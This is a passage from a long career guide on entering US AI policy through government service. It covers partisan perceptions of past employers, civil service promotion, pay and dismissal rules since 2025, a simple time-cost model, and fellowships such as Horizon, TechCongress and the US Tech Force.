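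Burns's problem was a company on his CV rather than a government post, but it worked much like a party label, because his employer's name seems to have mattered more than what he did there. Researchers who plan to move from a frontier company into government face a risk that better qualifications can't reduce.

Fall looked like a safer choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. His first-term record may have helped him get the post, but he resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, while Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men. Neither explanation involves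 Fall's politics.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director three weeks after becoming head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. By 8 November, when ABC News published the Associated Press story, it had not done so, and Raman was still doing both jobs.

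By then the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

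Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

These changes affect how much working at the centre will help its staff later. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, though a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the UK's AI Security Institute came out in July. A tester without published work has less to show a future employer. If politicians have been choosing which results to release, the employer may also wonder how independent the testing was, even if the tester did everything properly.

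### Anthropic's Democratic hires

Anthropic also annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several former Biden staff early in 2025, two people familiar with the situation told The Information. The company was looking for someone to run its government relations, and by June it was close to hiring a Republican. After further internal discussion, it instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

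Heck already knew the company, which was an advantage, but the decision put a former Obama official in charge of relations with a Republican White House. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said soon afterwards that the company was bringing in another person, who would report to Heck and be its main contact in Washington. He would not say which party the new person belonged to.

Anthropic looked for balance elsewhere. It used lobbying firms with ties to each party, the Washington Examiner reported, and later put Chris Liddell on its board. The arguments over policy continued in October 2025, when Clark published an essay warning about unpredictable AI systems and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called it "fearmongering" that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied that the company and the White House agreed on most AI policy, but he continued to call for enforceable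 federal safeguards.

Party affiliation came up again during the June 2026 dispute over export controls. According to Axios, the company enlisted an outside cybersecurity expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, the former cyber defence chief whose clearance Trump had revoked, then praised the expert, which made matters worse.

The dispute was partly about how dangerous the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was. An expert's party has no bearing on that technical question, but it gave officials a reason to discount the expert's opinion. They were still willing to listen to the company's own engineers. Similarly, on the most polarised subjects, people in the public opinion experiments responded only to messages from a party.

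Nobody knows how much the hires contributed to the conflict. Anthropic had also opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws and refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and either would have caused friction no matter who ran its Washington office. By the Revolving Door Project's count, OpenAI employed more former senior Biden officials than Anthropic did, yet it had far less trouble with the administration. Democratic hires alone therefore don't explain the hostility. They more likely encouraged officials to see Anthropic's policy disagreements as party politics.

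### Jobs that come with a party

Political appointees and most congressional aides acquire a party label almost automatically. Anyone who reads "legislative assistant to Senator Smith" on a CV can look up the senator's party. Even committees usually have separate majority and minority staffs.

A party label can suggest stronger views than the person holds. A 23-year-old may take a job with a moderate senator because that office replied first, and then spend years explaining it to employers from the other party. People can also work for Congress without taking a side. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members of both parties, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes. All three hire staff for their expertise and expect them to be neutral.

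Career civil servants are formally neutral too. Agencies are supposed to hire them on merit, and the Hatch Act of 1939 limits their political activity. An export-control analyst who stays for fifteen years may work for three or four presidents. Military officers also serve whoever wins the election. Nakasone took over the NSA in 2018 under Trump and stayed for three years under Biden, which makes it hard to assign him to either party.

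Others may still treat a career official as partisan, often because of when they joined. The Revolving Door Project seems to have done so in its list of "former Biden officials". The White House did much the same when it sent home NSC staff in January 2025, although many had accepted a posting from their own department.

The subject someone worked on can also make them look partisan. A specialist who joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 was doing technical work for a standards agency. After the new administration removed "safety" from the institute's name and accused its predecessors of censorship, that job could look like support for Biden's AI policy. Staying through a change of president, as Paul Christiano did at CAISI, the renamed institute, is probably the best evidence of neutrality an official can offer.

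Britain separates political and career posts more firmly, but people can still move between them. Sue Gray, a senior civil servant, led the official inquiry into parties held in government buildings during the Covid lockdowns. The inquiry badly damaged Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister. In 2023 Gray left to become chief of staff to Keir Starmer, the Labour leader. Some Conservatives then argued that her inquiry could not have been impartial, though her new job didn't change its evidence. A career official who takes an openly political job may invite the same suspicion about their earlier work.

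### When the label helps

A party label is a qualification for someone who wants to return to government as an appointee. A new administration can't get to know every candidate, so it looks for people who have already served its side. Fall's first-term record fits this pattern.

A party label can also make a person more persuasive. If Guisinger and Saunders are right that only party messages change opinions on the most polarised issues, a neutral expert may fail to persuade the public on them, while a Republican former official could still persuade Republicans. That gives advocacy groups a further reason to hire open partisans from both parties. A think tank too small to do so could ask a former official from the other party to co-write a paper or join its own expert at a briefing.

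How soon a party label helps someone get appointed depends on elections. Republican appointees who left in January 2009 had to wait eight years for their party to regain the White House, and those who left in January 2021 waited four. Biden's appointees can't return under a Democratic president before January 2029. Appointees who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years could return in time for some of them or spend the whole period outside government. Congressional staff are less exposed to election losses, because the minority party keeps its members' offices and some committee staff.

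Serving in one administration also doesn't always protect someone under a later one of the same party. Krebs served in Trump's first term, and that didn't protect him in the second. Democrats may similarly hold company jobs against people. If the next Democratic administration followed the Revolving Door Project's advice about whom not to rehire, someone who left the Biden White House for OpenAI could be at a disadvantage under Republicans because of the Biden job and under Democrats because of the OpenAI job.

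## Promotion, pay and job security

Career civil servants in the United States traditionally accepted slow promotion and modest pay in return for a job that was very hard to lose. Since 2025 the job has become easier to lose, and although the rules now allow faster promotion, promotion has sped up little in practice.

### The General Schedule

The federal government pays most of its white-collar staff on the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades with ten pay steps in each. A new graduate usually starts at GS-5 or GS-7, someone with a master's degree at GS-9 and someone with a doctorate at GS-11. In policy work, people normally go up two grades at a time until GS-11 and one at a time after that, so getting from GS-9 to GS-15 takes five promotions. The Senior Executive Service, which ranks above GS-15, consists of the few thousand managers who work just below the political appointees.

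For more than seventy years, most GS employees also had to spend 52 weeks in one grade before moving to the next. Congress introduced this rule in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep wartime expansion from leaving the civil service with a permanent surplus of highly graded staff. The law expired in 1978, but the rule survived as a regulation. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, tried to abolish it in the 1990s and again in 2008. OPM proposed this again in *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), describing the wait as an arbitrary obstacle. It published the final rule ending the requirement on 19 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

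Under the old rule, five promotions took at least five years. The minimum will probably stay close to that for someone who learns the work entirely while moving up the career ladder, because OPM has kept a separate standard that normally requires a year of specialised experience as difficult as the work of the grade below. For example, a GS-9 analyst normally can't qualify for GS-12 without a year of work at the GS-11 level.

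The change helps people hired below the grade they qualify for. Suppose an engineer with eight years at a chip company takes a GS-11 job at the Bureau of Industry and Security to get into government. Under the old rule, the engineer would have had to wait a year for each internal promotion, even with enough experience for a GS-13 post, unless they competed for a job open to the public. The new rule lets the bureau promote the engineer as soon as it has a suitable post. Agencies may still set their own waiting periods.

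OPM doesn't expect a rush of promotions. It points to China Lake, a Navy weapons centre that replaced grades with broad pay bands and dropped the 52-week wait. Staff there at first moved up more slowly than people on the General Schedule. Some AI jobs were never subject to the wait. It didn't cover the "excepted service", which includes most intelligence officers and government lawyers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has long had its own pay bands.

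In the upper grades, competition usually delays promotion more than any waiting period does. Agencies advertise many junior posts as career ladders, such as GS-9 to GS-12, and a manager can promote the employee to the top of that range without competition. After that, employees typically have to compete for a new job, the Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit that works to improve government, told OPM. A good GS-14 post may open only when someone leaves. An official who takes one year for each of the first three promotions and three or four for each of the last two would need nine to eleven years to get from GS-9 to GS-15.

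The Partnership supported ending the wait but warned that this alone wouldn't change how agencies promote people. It also asked how managers could use performance ratings to choose whom to promote if OPM pushed most staff towards the middle rating. OPM has since limited high ratings to 40% of employees, which it calls "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). With fewer top ratings available, a record of demanding assignments may count for more. In the commentary *OPM is ending a promotion rule* (2026), Tarquinii, a former federal human resources chief, argues that managers need to watch more closely who gets those assignments. A newcomer can ask a prospective boss what the last two people in the job worked on and where they went next.

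### Pay

In 2026 a GS-14 employee at step 5 earns $163,104 in Washington, according to OPM. A new GS-9 there earns about $70,000 and a new GS-15 about $170,000. A legal cap keeps even the longest-serving GS-15s just below $200,000.

Frontier AI companies have commonly advertised policy jobs for experienced people at well over $200,000, usually with shares on top. If such a job paid $250,000, a GS-14 who could get it would give up about $87,000 a year in salary by staying in government, or roughly $520,000 over six years. The shares could be worth more than the difference in salary, or very little.

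That comparison doesn't apply to most junior officials, because no company would hire a typical GS-9 for a senior policy post. Their realistic alternatives are think tanks and congressional offices, which often start people on no better pay. Government also offers benefits that reward staying. The basic federal pension requires five years of service, so someone who leaves after four gets back only their own contributions. The government forgives public servants' remaining student debt after ten years of payments, but work for many nonprofits counts too, so an official can move to a think tank without restarting the ten years.

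### Military ranks and British grades

Military officers are promoted on a more predictable schedule, and British civil servants on a much looser one. The rank equivalences in the table are approximate, and organisations draw them differently. The Army figures are typical times, which change with the size of the force.

| General Schedule | Earliest arrival from GS-9 | US Army | Usual years as an officer | British civil service |
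|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | Start | First lieutenant | 2 | Executive Officer |
| GS-11 and GS-12 | 1–2 years | Captain | 4 | Higher Executive Officer |
| GS-13 | 3 years | Major | 10 | Senior Executive Officer |
| GS-14 | 4 years | Lieutenant colonel | 16 | Grade 7 |
| GS-15 | 5 years | Colonel | 22 | Grade 6 |

US military promotion boards consider officers in yearly groups, and an officer passed over twice usually has to leave. Very good officers can get ahead of their group by a year or two, but rarely by more. Many officers first do policy work in the Pentagon as majors or lieutenant colonels, so someone who joins at 22 may be in their mid-thirties before working on how the armed forces use AI. A new officer usually owes four or five years of active service. The traditional pension starts only after 20 years, which gives a major with 14 years' service a strong reason not to leave for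 a think tank.

Britain has no general minimum time in a grade. Civil servants move up by applying for advertised posts, and since pay rarely rises much within a grade, changing jobs is the main way to earn more. A strong graduate on the Fast Stream, the main graduate scheme, can reach Grade 7 in three to five years. A Grade 7 typically leads a small policy team and sends advice to ministers, so an ambitious 22-year-old can gain influence sooner in Whitehall than in most US agencies. However, people often move on just as they begin to understand a subject, and the pay is lower. A Grade 7 in London earns about £60,000 to £70,000, far less than a GS-14 in Washington. The UK's AI Security Institute pays its technical specialists considerably more than normal civil service rates.

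### Whether to start at the bottom

80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who bring a lot of relevant career capital from outside government and those who are already fairly senior civil servants. The chip engineer in the earlier example could qualify, especially if the bureau offered a GS-13 or GS-14 post to start. People with a policy master's degree, a law degree or a doctorate can also enter at a higher grade.

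80,000 Hours' 2019 guide *Working in US AI policy* roughly estimates how much of a career the average employee spends in the Senior Executive Service. Its very simple model, which assumes that only staff based in Washington get in, gives 6%, or about two and a half years out of forty. Most people never get in, though, and some stay for decades. The guide also reports that people who know government well expected ambitious recruits to rise much faster than normal, but thought promotion was generally slower than in other industries because government is often less meritocratic.

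However, junior staff can have more responsibility than their grade suggests, and this is the best argument for taking a junior post. A 23-year-old Army lieutenant may command a platoon of about 40 soldiers. A diplomat on a first posting decides visa cases alone and may supervise local staff. In a regulatory agency, a GS-11 or GS-12 analyst often writes the first draft of part of a rule. Senior officials will edit the draft, but they seldom have time to reconsider every definition in it. In a small, new office, the analyst may be the only person available to write it. 80,000 Hours says that people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to agency staff and congressional aides.

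Junior staff can also stop mistakes. An analyst who notices that a draft export control would cover the wrong chips can say so without holding a high grade, though their boss has to listen. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had more often helped by preventing a harmful policy than by bringing about a remarkably good one. Most of the mid-level and senior officials it spoke to could describe a large positive effect of their work, some involving hundreds of millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories, and people who felt they had achieved nothing may have been less likely to stay in government or to talk.

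Early responsibility is also risky, because a beginner who drafts a rule may do harm without noticing. 80,000 Hours warns that a bad government policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report.

Training is another reason to start early. The State Department can spend nearly two years teaching Chinese to a diplomat on full pay. The military sends some officers to graduate school, and intelligence agencies put new analysts through months of instruction. Few think tanks could afford any of this. Agencies often require further service in return, so the training suits people who expect to stay for a while.

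These arguments are largely compatible with the advice from 80,000 Hours, which concerns how long people take to become senior. The arguments favor choosing a job by its office instead of its grade. A GS-9 job writing first drafts on export controls may be worth taking, while a GS-12 job processing travel claims in the same department probably isn't. An applicant can ask who writes first drafts and how many people must approve them.

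### Dismissals and layoffs since 2025

Before 2025, federal employees who had completed probation, normally a year, were very hard to dismiss. The agency had to give notice and reasons, and the employee could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that removals and appeals often took a year or more, and that agencies therefore seldom removed anyone.

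New staff were the easiest to cut, and in February 2025 agencies fired about 25,000 probationary workers. Around 220,000 federal employees had less than a year's service in 2024, so roughly one in nine of the newest staff were fired. A federal judge in California found that OPM had unlawfully directed the firings but did not order agencies to take the workers back. The government has appealed. According to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*, its lawyers argued that OPM acted within its authority and that the workers were "simply out of luck". Many of the AI experts hired under Biden were also recent recruits, which helps explain how the new administration could remove most of them so quickly.

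Completing probation has also become harder. Under a rule the president issued in 2025, new employees keep their jobs after probation only if their agency decides that their performance justifies it. Previously, they became permanent unless a manager acted to prevent it.

Far more people left through resignation offers than through firings. Roughly 150,000 accepted a deferred resignation in 2025, agreeing to leave after several months at home on full pay. In June 2026 the White House announced that the federal workforce was at its lowest level since 1966. OPM has since written this use of paid leave into its regulations, as Federal News Network's *OPM cements rule allowing paid leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons* (2026) reported, so future administrations can repeat the offer.

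Agencies also carried out formal layoffs, known as reductions in force. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead with its plans for large layoffs while lawsuits continued. That month the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people in Washington, including nearly 250 Foreign Service officers. Managers chose many of them based on the office they were working in at the time, so a good record gave them little protection.

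Layoff rules have traditionally protected people with permanent status and long service. In March 2026, OPM's *Reduction in Force* (2026) proposed giving performance priority over both. That could help a talented junior analyst keep a job that would previously have gone to a colleague with twenty years' service. But because of the 40% limit on high ratings, some good junior staff will miss out on the rating they would need.

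### Policy staff whom agencies can remove at will

In June 2026 the president moved about 8,000 federal policy staff into Schedule Policy/Career, a category without normal job protection that he had created by executive order on his first day back in office. They can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board if an agency suspends, demotes or fires them, according to *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie 2026).

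The order covered far fewer employees than many people had feared. The administration had estimated that about 50,000 would move, or 2% of the federal workforce, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons*. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix, some of them held by several people. The head of OPM said 97% were at GS-15 or above. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, thinks the administration chose a small, senior group to strengthen its position in court and will add others later.

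Commerce, which contains both CAISI and the export control bureau, is among the five departments with the most listed positions. Most of the GS-13 and GS-14 staff in the order work at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' rules and spending and has shaped how the government uses AI. OMB has 518 employees, and the appendix lists 137 of its positions. At other agencies, an official promoted to GS-15 in a policy job may now lose protection that mid-level staff keep.

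The administration argues that voters elect a president to change policy and that career staff shouldn't be able to block it. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites figures showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a seriously poor performer. The White House also says that the affected positions remain career jobs filled on merit, and that managers won't consider party when they remove people. Opponents doubt the last promise, because an official fired for "subversion of presidential directives" can no longer challenge the charge before an independent tribunal. Several unions and campaign groups are suing.

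Employees outside the new category have also lost some protection. In July 2026 OPM gave itself the power to remove employees anywhere in government over their conduct or suitability, and closed most routes of appeal (Wagner 2026, *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings*, in the trade publication Government Executive). A month later it finished rules that move several kinds of appeal from the independent board to itself (Wagner 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*), so an employee may have to appeal to an agency that answers to the president.

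Courts have been more sceptical of the administration's broadest claim, that Article II of the Constitution lets the president fire career staff regardless of civil service laws. The Justice Department used this claim to dismiss prosecutors and immigration judges. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled in New York that the firing of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, was unlawful, and awarded her five months' back pay. He wrote that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation’s constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's case proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

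A federal appeals court has also agreed to hear the question before all its judges instead of the usual panel of three (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Its decision, or a later one from the Supreme Court, will probably settle how much protection the civil service laws still give employees. An employee who wins can still spend more than a year out of work first. For someone using government service as preparation for AI governance work, that delay matters more than the back pay.

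Job losses may create openings for those who remain. The Partnership for Public Service notes that senior career leadership has thinned dramatically, and someone has to take over the work of the managers who left. A capable GS-12 might get a GS-14's responsibilities years early, with or without the higher grade, but would have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

Nothing comparable has happened in Britain. In 2025 ministers told departments to cut their administrative costs by 15% by 2030, and expected this to eliminate about 10,000 posts, but they left the legal protection of permanent staff broadly intact.

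### A simple model of the time cost

The important decisions may already have been made by the time someone has spent six years becoming useful. The following model illustrates this risk with assumed rather than measured numbers.

Suppose the opportunity to influence AI policy closes at a constant annual rate h. With h = 0.05, there is about a 5% chance each year that it closes. The probability that it is still open after T years is e^(−hT). Someone who starts direct AI governance work now contributes one unit of value a year until the opportunity closes, for an expected total of 1/h.

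Someone else first serves in government for T years. Work during service is worth a share a of direct work, and the experience then multiplies their later impact by m. Their expected total is

a(1 − e^(−hT))/h + m·e^(−hT)/h

The first part is the value produced while serving, and the second is the value produced afterwards if the chance is still open. Setting this above 1/h and rearranging gives the condition for service to pay:

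m > a + (1 − a)e^(hT)

The table uses a = 0.5, so that a year in government is worth half a year of direct work.

| Years of service | Chance closes slowly (h = 0.05) | Chance closes fast (h = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 4.19 |

At the slow rate, the chance halves in about 14 years, and six years of service need to make a person only 17% more effective. That seems a modest requirement for someone who learns how rules get written and meets the people who write them. At the fast rate, the chance halves in about three and a half years, and six years of service must more than double the person's impact. Two years need to add 25%, which a good post could plausibly do. The lobbying studies measured revenue, so they are little help in checking that figure.

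The results depend heavily on a, the value of the government job relative to the outside alternative. For a junior job with no connection to AI, a may be close to zero, and six years at the fast rate would then require a multiplier of 3.32. For an analyst who drafts chip controls, a might be 0.8, which lowers the required multiplier to 1.46. If a is above 1, service is worthwhile even if it adds nothing to the person's later career. A GS-11 who drafts policy can therefore be in a better position than a GS-13 who doesn't.

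Two forecasts from November 2026 roughly match the two rates. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. Those dates are about 13 and 3 years from the end of 2026.

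The chance could close before or after such AI arrives, though. Governments may make many of their most important decisions once they can see what the systems do, just as Commerce imposed its controls on Anthropic's models only after Anthropic had released them. People who already hold office could then matter more than before. The chance could also close earlier, if a law or an international agreement fixes the main rules before the most capable systems exist. Very capable AI might also take over much of the analysis that junior officials now do, while a person keeps the authority to sign a rule. Someone who shares Patel's timeline could therefore reasonably use a rate below 0.2, and someone who shares Erdil's could use one above 0.05.

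The model leaves out some drawbacks and benefits. It assumes that the multiplier lasts, although contacts and knowledge of who decides what can fade within a few years. It also assumes that the person who goes straight into AI governance doesn't improve with practice, which makes service look better than it is. With the new risk of dismissal, an official who loses a job after one year has spent less time, but may have learned too little for the year to be worthwhile. A post that teaches a lot in its first two years therefore suits someone who expects the chance to close fast, with the higher grades as a bonus.

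## Fellowships, details and other short routes

Fellowships, temporary details and fixed-term technical jobs can put someone directly into an office that works on AI for a year or two, without starting low on the General Schedule. Under the assumptions of the model above, one year of service needs to make a person only 11% more effective afterwards to be worth the time, even if the chance to influence AI policy is closing fast.

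| Route | Who pays | Who chooses | Usual length | Recent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon, from donations | Horizon, then the host office | 6 months for juniors, otherwise 12 and renewable | 35 in 2026 |
| TechCongress | TechCongress, from donations | TechCongress, then the congressional office | 10 or 12 months | 15 in 2026 |
| AAAS science fellowships | Host agency or a scientific society | AAAS or the society, then the host | 1 year, sometimes 2 | Over 200 a year in the early 2020s |
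| Detail under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agency, home employer or both | Agency | Up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | No published total found |
| US Tech Force | Hiring agency | Personnel office screens, agency hires | 2 years | About 500 by November 2026 |
| Army's Detachment 201 | Army | Army | Part-time | 7 since 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | The institute | Often about 2 years | Over 100 technical staff |

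### Fellowships in Congress, agencies and think tanks

Horizon places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for applications for the 2027 group. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, receive a base salary of $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. Fellows receive $130,000 and can also choose Congress or an agency. Horizon has just added a senior level, at $190,000 or more, for people with about 12 years' experience. Everyone gets a further $17,000 in place of benefits. A fellow in an agency may therefore earn more than a GS-12 colleague, who made about $115,000 in 2025.

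Applicants answer written questions, do interviews and complete a short paid work test. Successful applicants train remotely and part-time for three months, learning how the government works and how to write memos. They then spend about two months approaching offices, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. The host directs the fellow's work but doesn't pay for it, which probably helps explain why nearly every fellow finds a host. People who already know government can apply instead to the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which skips this preparation.

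Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship* reports more than 80 placements since 2022, not counting the 35 people it was training and placing in 2026. The foundation Open Philanthropy incubated and initially funded the programme, giving almost $3 million for the 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Some critics call this kind of funding a conflict of interest, a charge Horizon rejects.

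TechCongress places engineers, scientists and other technologists only in Congress. According to TechCongress, early-career fellows receive the equivalent of $73,500 a year for a ten-month term, and people with at least eight years' experience receive $96,750 for twelve months. After a three-week orientation, fellows interview with offices, then report to a senior staffer and do much the same work as permanent aides, including drafting bills and preparing for hearings. The group wanted up to 20 fellows for 2026, split evenly between the parties, and placed 15. It tells applicants that no single funder provides more than 20% of its budget and that funders have no influence over selection or placement.

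Many of these fellows have never worked in government. Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* describes the aim as giving people "a master's in Congress". The comparison is reasonable for the knowledge of procedure a fellow can gain, and fellows also leave with a network of aides. But a ten-month term can end before a bill the fellow worked on gets a vote.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a similar program since 1973. It is open to American scientists with doctorates and to engineers with a master's degree and some experience. Most fellows go to executive agencies, which pay for them. A smaller group goes to Congress, usually funded by a scientific society that picks its own fellow. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists a Biophysical Society fellowship, for example. AI is one of many subjects in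 the program, so a computer scientist who wants to work on it has to find a host that does. Agencies that have lost staff and money since 2025 may have fewer places.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, runs a Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship that involves no government post. More than 3,700 people applied for 2026, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Fellows in the AI safety group work at the Federation on proposals for the government to adopt. One of their proposals would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, test AI models against the government's classified benchmarks, leaving the final decision with the director of the NSA. It identifies the contracts the Defense Department could use and estimates a first-year cost of $30–75 million.

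A busy official could use a paper like that. The fellow who writes it learns to think about legal authority and cost, but doesn't see how departments argue over the draft and doesn't get access to anything classified. The fellowship is closer to a think tank job than to government service.

### Details from a university or nonprofit

A researcher who has worked for their current employer for at least 90 days can go to an agency on a detail under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. The agency confirms that the employer is eligible, and the two sign an agreement on the work and who pays the salary. The agency can pay all, some or none of the salary, and a foundation can cover the employer's share. The agreement lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more.

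People on details can lead projects but can't supervise federal staff, and they must follow federal ethics rules. If they resign from their home employer, the detail ends automatically. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes these rules and compares ways to bring AI experts into government for short periods.

Companies can't lend staff this way. Only universities, federally funded research centres and certain other public and nonprofit bodies qualify. According to the full report, hosted by LawAI, the exclusion covers public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, while OpenAI's position is unclear because it has both nonprofit and for-profit parts. An engineer at a frontier company could in principle join an eligible nonprofit, wait 90 days and then go on a detail, but would have to give up the company job.

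Agencies have two other ways to bring in company staff. They can appoint an expert or consultant, who may decline government pay and keep a salary from an outside employer. However, an expert can't do work that the agency's regular employees do, which rules out many ordinary policy jobs. Agencies can also use Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal competitive hiring. These appointees can do a wider range of work, but they get General Schedule pay and some can stay for only a month or two.

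### Bringing in experts during a crisis

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy concluded that the government could not bring in outside specialists within days if, say, a hostile group used a frontier model for cyberattacks. Even the quicker hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and an IPA detail can take a year.

Clearances add to the delay. The report estimates several months for a Secret clearance and at least six for TS/SCI, often closer to a year or more. Provisional clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict provisional staff so tightly that they can do little useful work. Experts the institute interviewed said that even people who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it, although the rules call for a decision within five working days.

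Pay in company shares is another obstacle. An official who owns shares in an AI developer could profit from decisions about AI, so ethics rules may require them to sell. Few engineers would sell their shares for a few weeks of service. Agencies can designate short-term staff as special government employees, who face looser conflict rules, but in the report's view this doesn't fully solve the problem.

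The institute's main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Agencies would hire and clear experts in advance, leave them in their normal jobs and call them up when needed, like military reservists. The institute's estimates of delay rest largely on interviews and guidance from the Partnership for Public Service, so they show the rough scale of the problem rather than a precise average. The official clearance figures for 2026 are broadly consistent with these estimates.

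During the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, the company's engineers were soon working with CAISI and the NSA in Washington without joining the government, so officials can sometimes get expert help very quickly. But those engineers wanted the government to lift its controls on their employer. An agency that needs an independent check of a company's claims can't use that company's staff.

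An expert who agrees to serve only when called can hold an expert appointment indefinitely. If an agency sponsored a clearance for that work, a former official at a think tank might be able to keep one current without returning to government full-time. The official would need an agency willing to plan ahead, and the report found that agencies use expert appointments rather sparingly.

### Technical hiring programmes

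The US Tech Force hires early-career technologists for two years as paid agency employees. OPM screens résumés and runs a technical assessment, then agencies pick from a shared list (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wanted the first group in place by the end of March 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

Hiring took much longer. FedScoop reported that in mid-April OPM was offering agencies more than 700 candidates. By May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 by 17 November, half the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

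Some officials have blamed the government's own hiring procedures. On a panel in June, the Energy Department's chief information officer said the steps after recruitment were lengthy. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's approval scheme for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference, the priority given to former service members in federal hiring, had made recruitment difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

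Even at half its planned size, the Tech Force is larger than earlier schemes. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, for example, hired around 250 people in a year (LawAI, *US Tech Force*). The Pentagon recruits through the Tech Force under the name War Force (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Tech Force recruits may learn less about policy than congressional fellows do, because the programme mainly hires engineers to build and run government technology. An applicant interested in AI governance should ask whether the team writes rules for AI or mostly builds software with it.

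More experienced technologists can become Presidential Innovation Fellows for a year. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, says the 2026 class has 17 people in ten agencies. The hosts include the Executive Office of the President and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.

### Reserve commissions and the UK AI Security Institute

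The Army's Detachment 201 makes technology executives part-time officers in the Army Reserve who advise on targeted technology projects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). The first four joined in June 2025 from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and three more followed in June 2026. All entered as lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually reach after about 16 years. The Navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

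The Army's Detachment 201 gives tech executives access to senior officers while they keep their company jobs. It is of no use to junior researchers, because the Army wants people who have already run large technical projects. Dan Driscoll swore in the second group of executives as Army secretary (DefenseScoop, *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026) and joined OpenAI five months later.

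In Britain, the AI Security Institute hires researchers, engineers and policy staff directly, often for about two years. Its 2025 advertisements offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. Departments and universities can also lend it staff. The institute tests frontier models before and after release, so its staff may see unreleased systems and work with the developers' safety teams. Few fellowships offer such access, and the work also produces published research. Foreign nationals who meet the residence requirement for a Security Check may be able to join, whereas nearly all the American programmes require citizenship.

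### Routes that have closed

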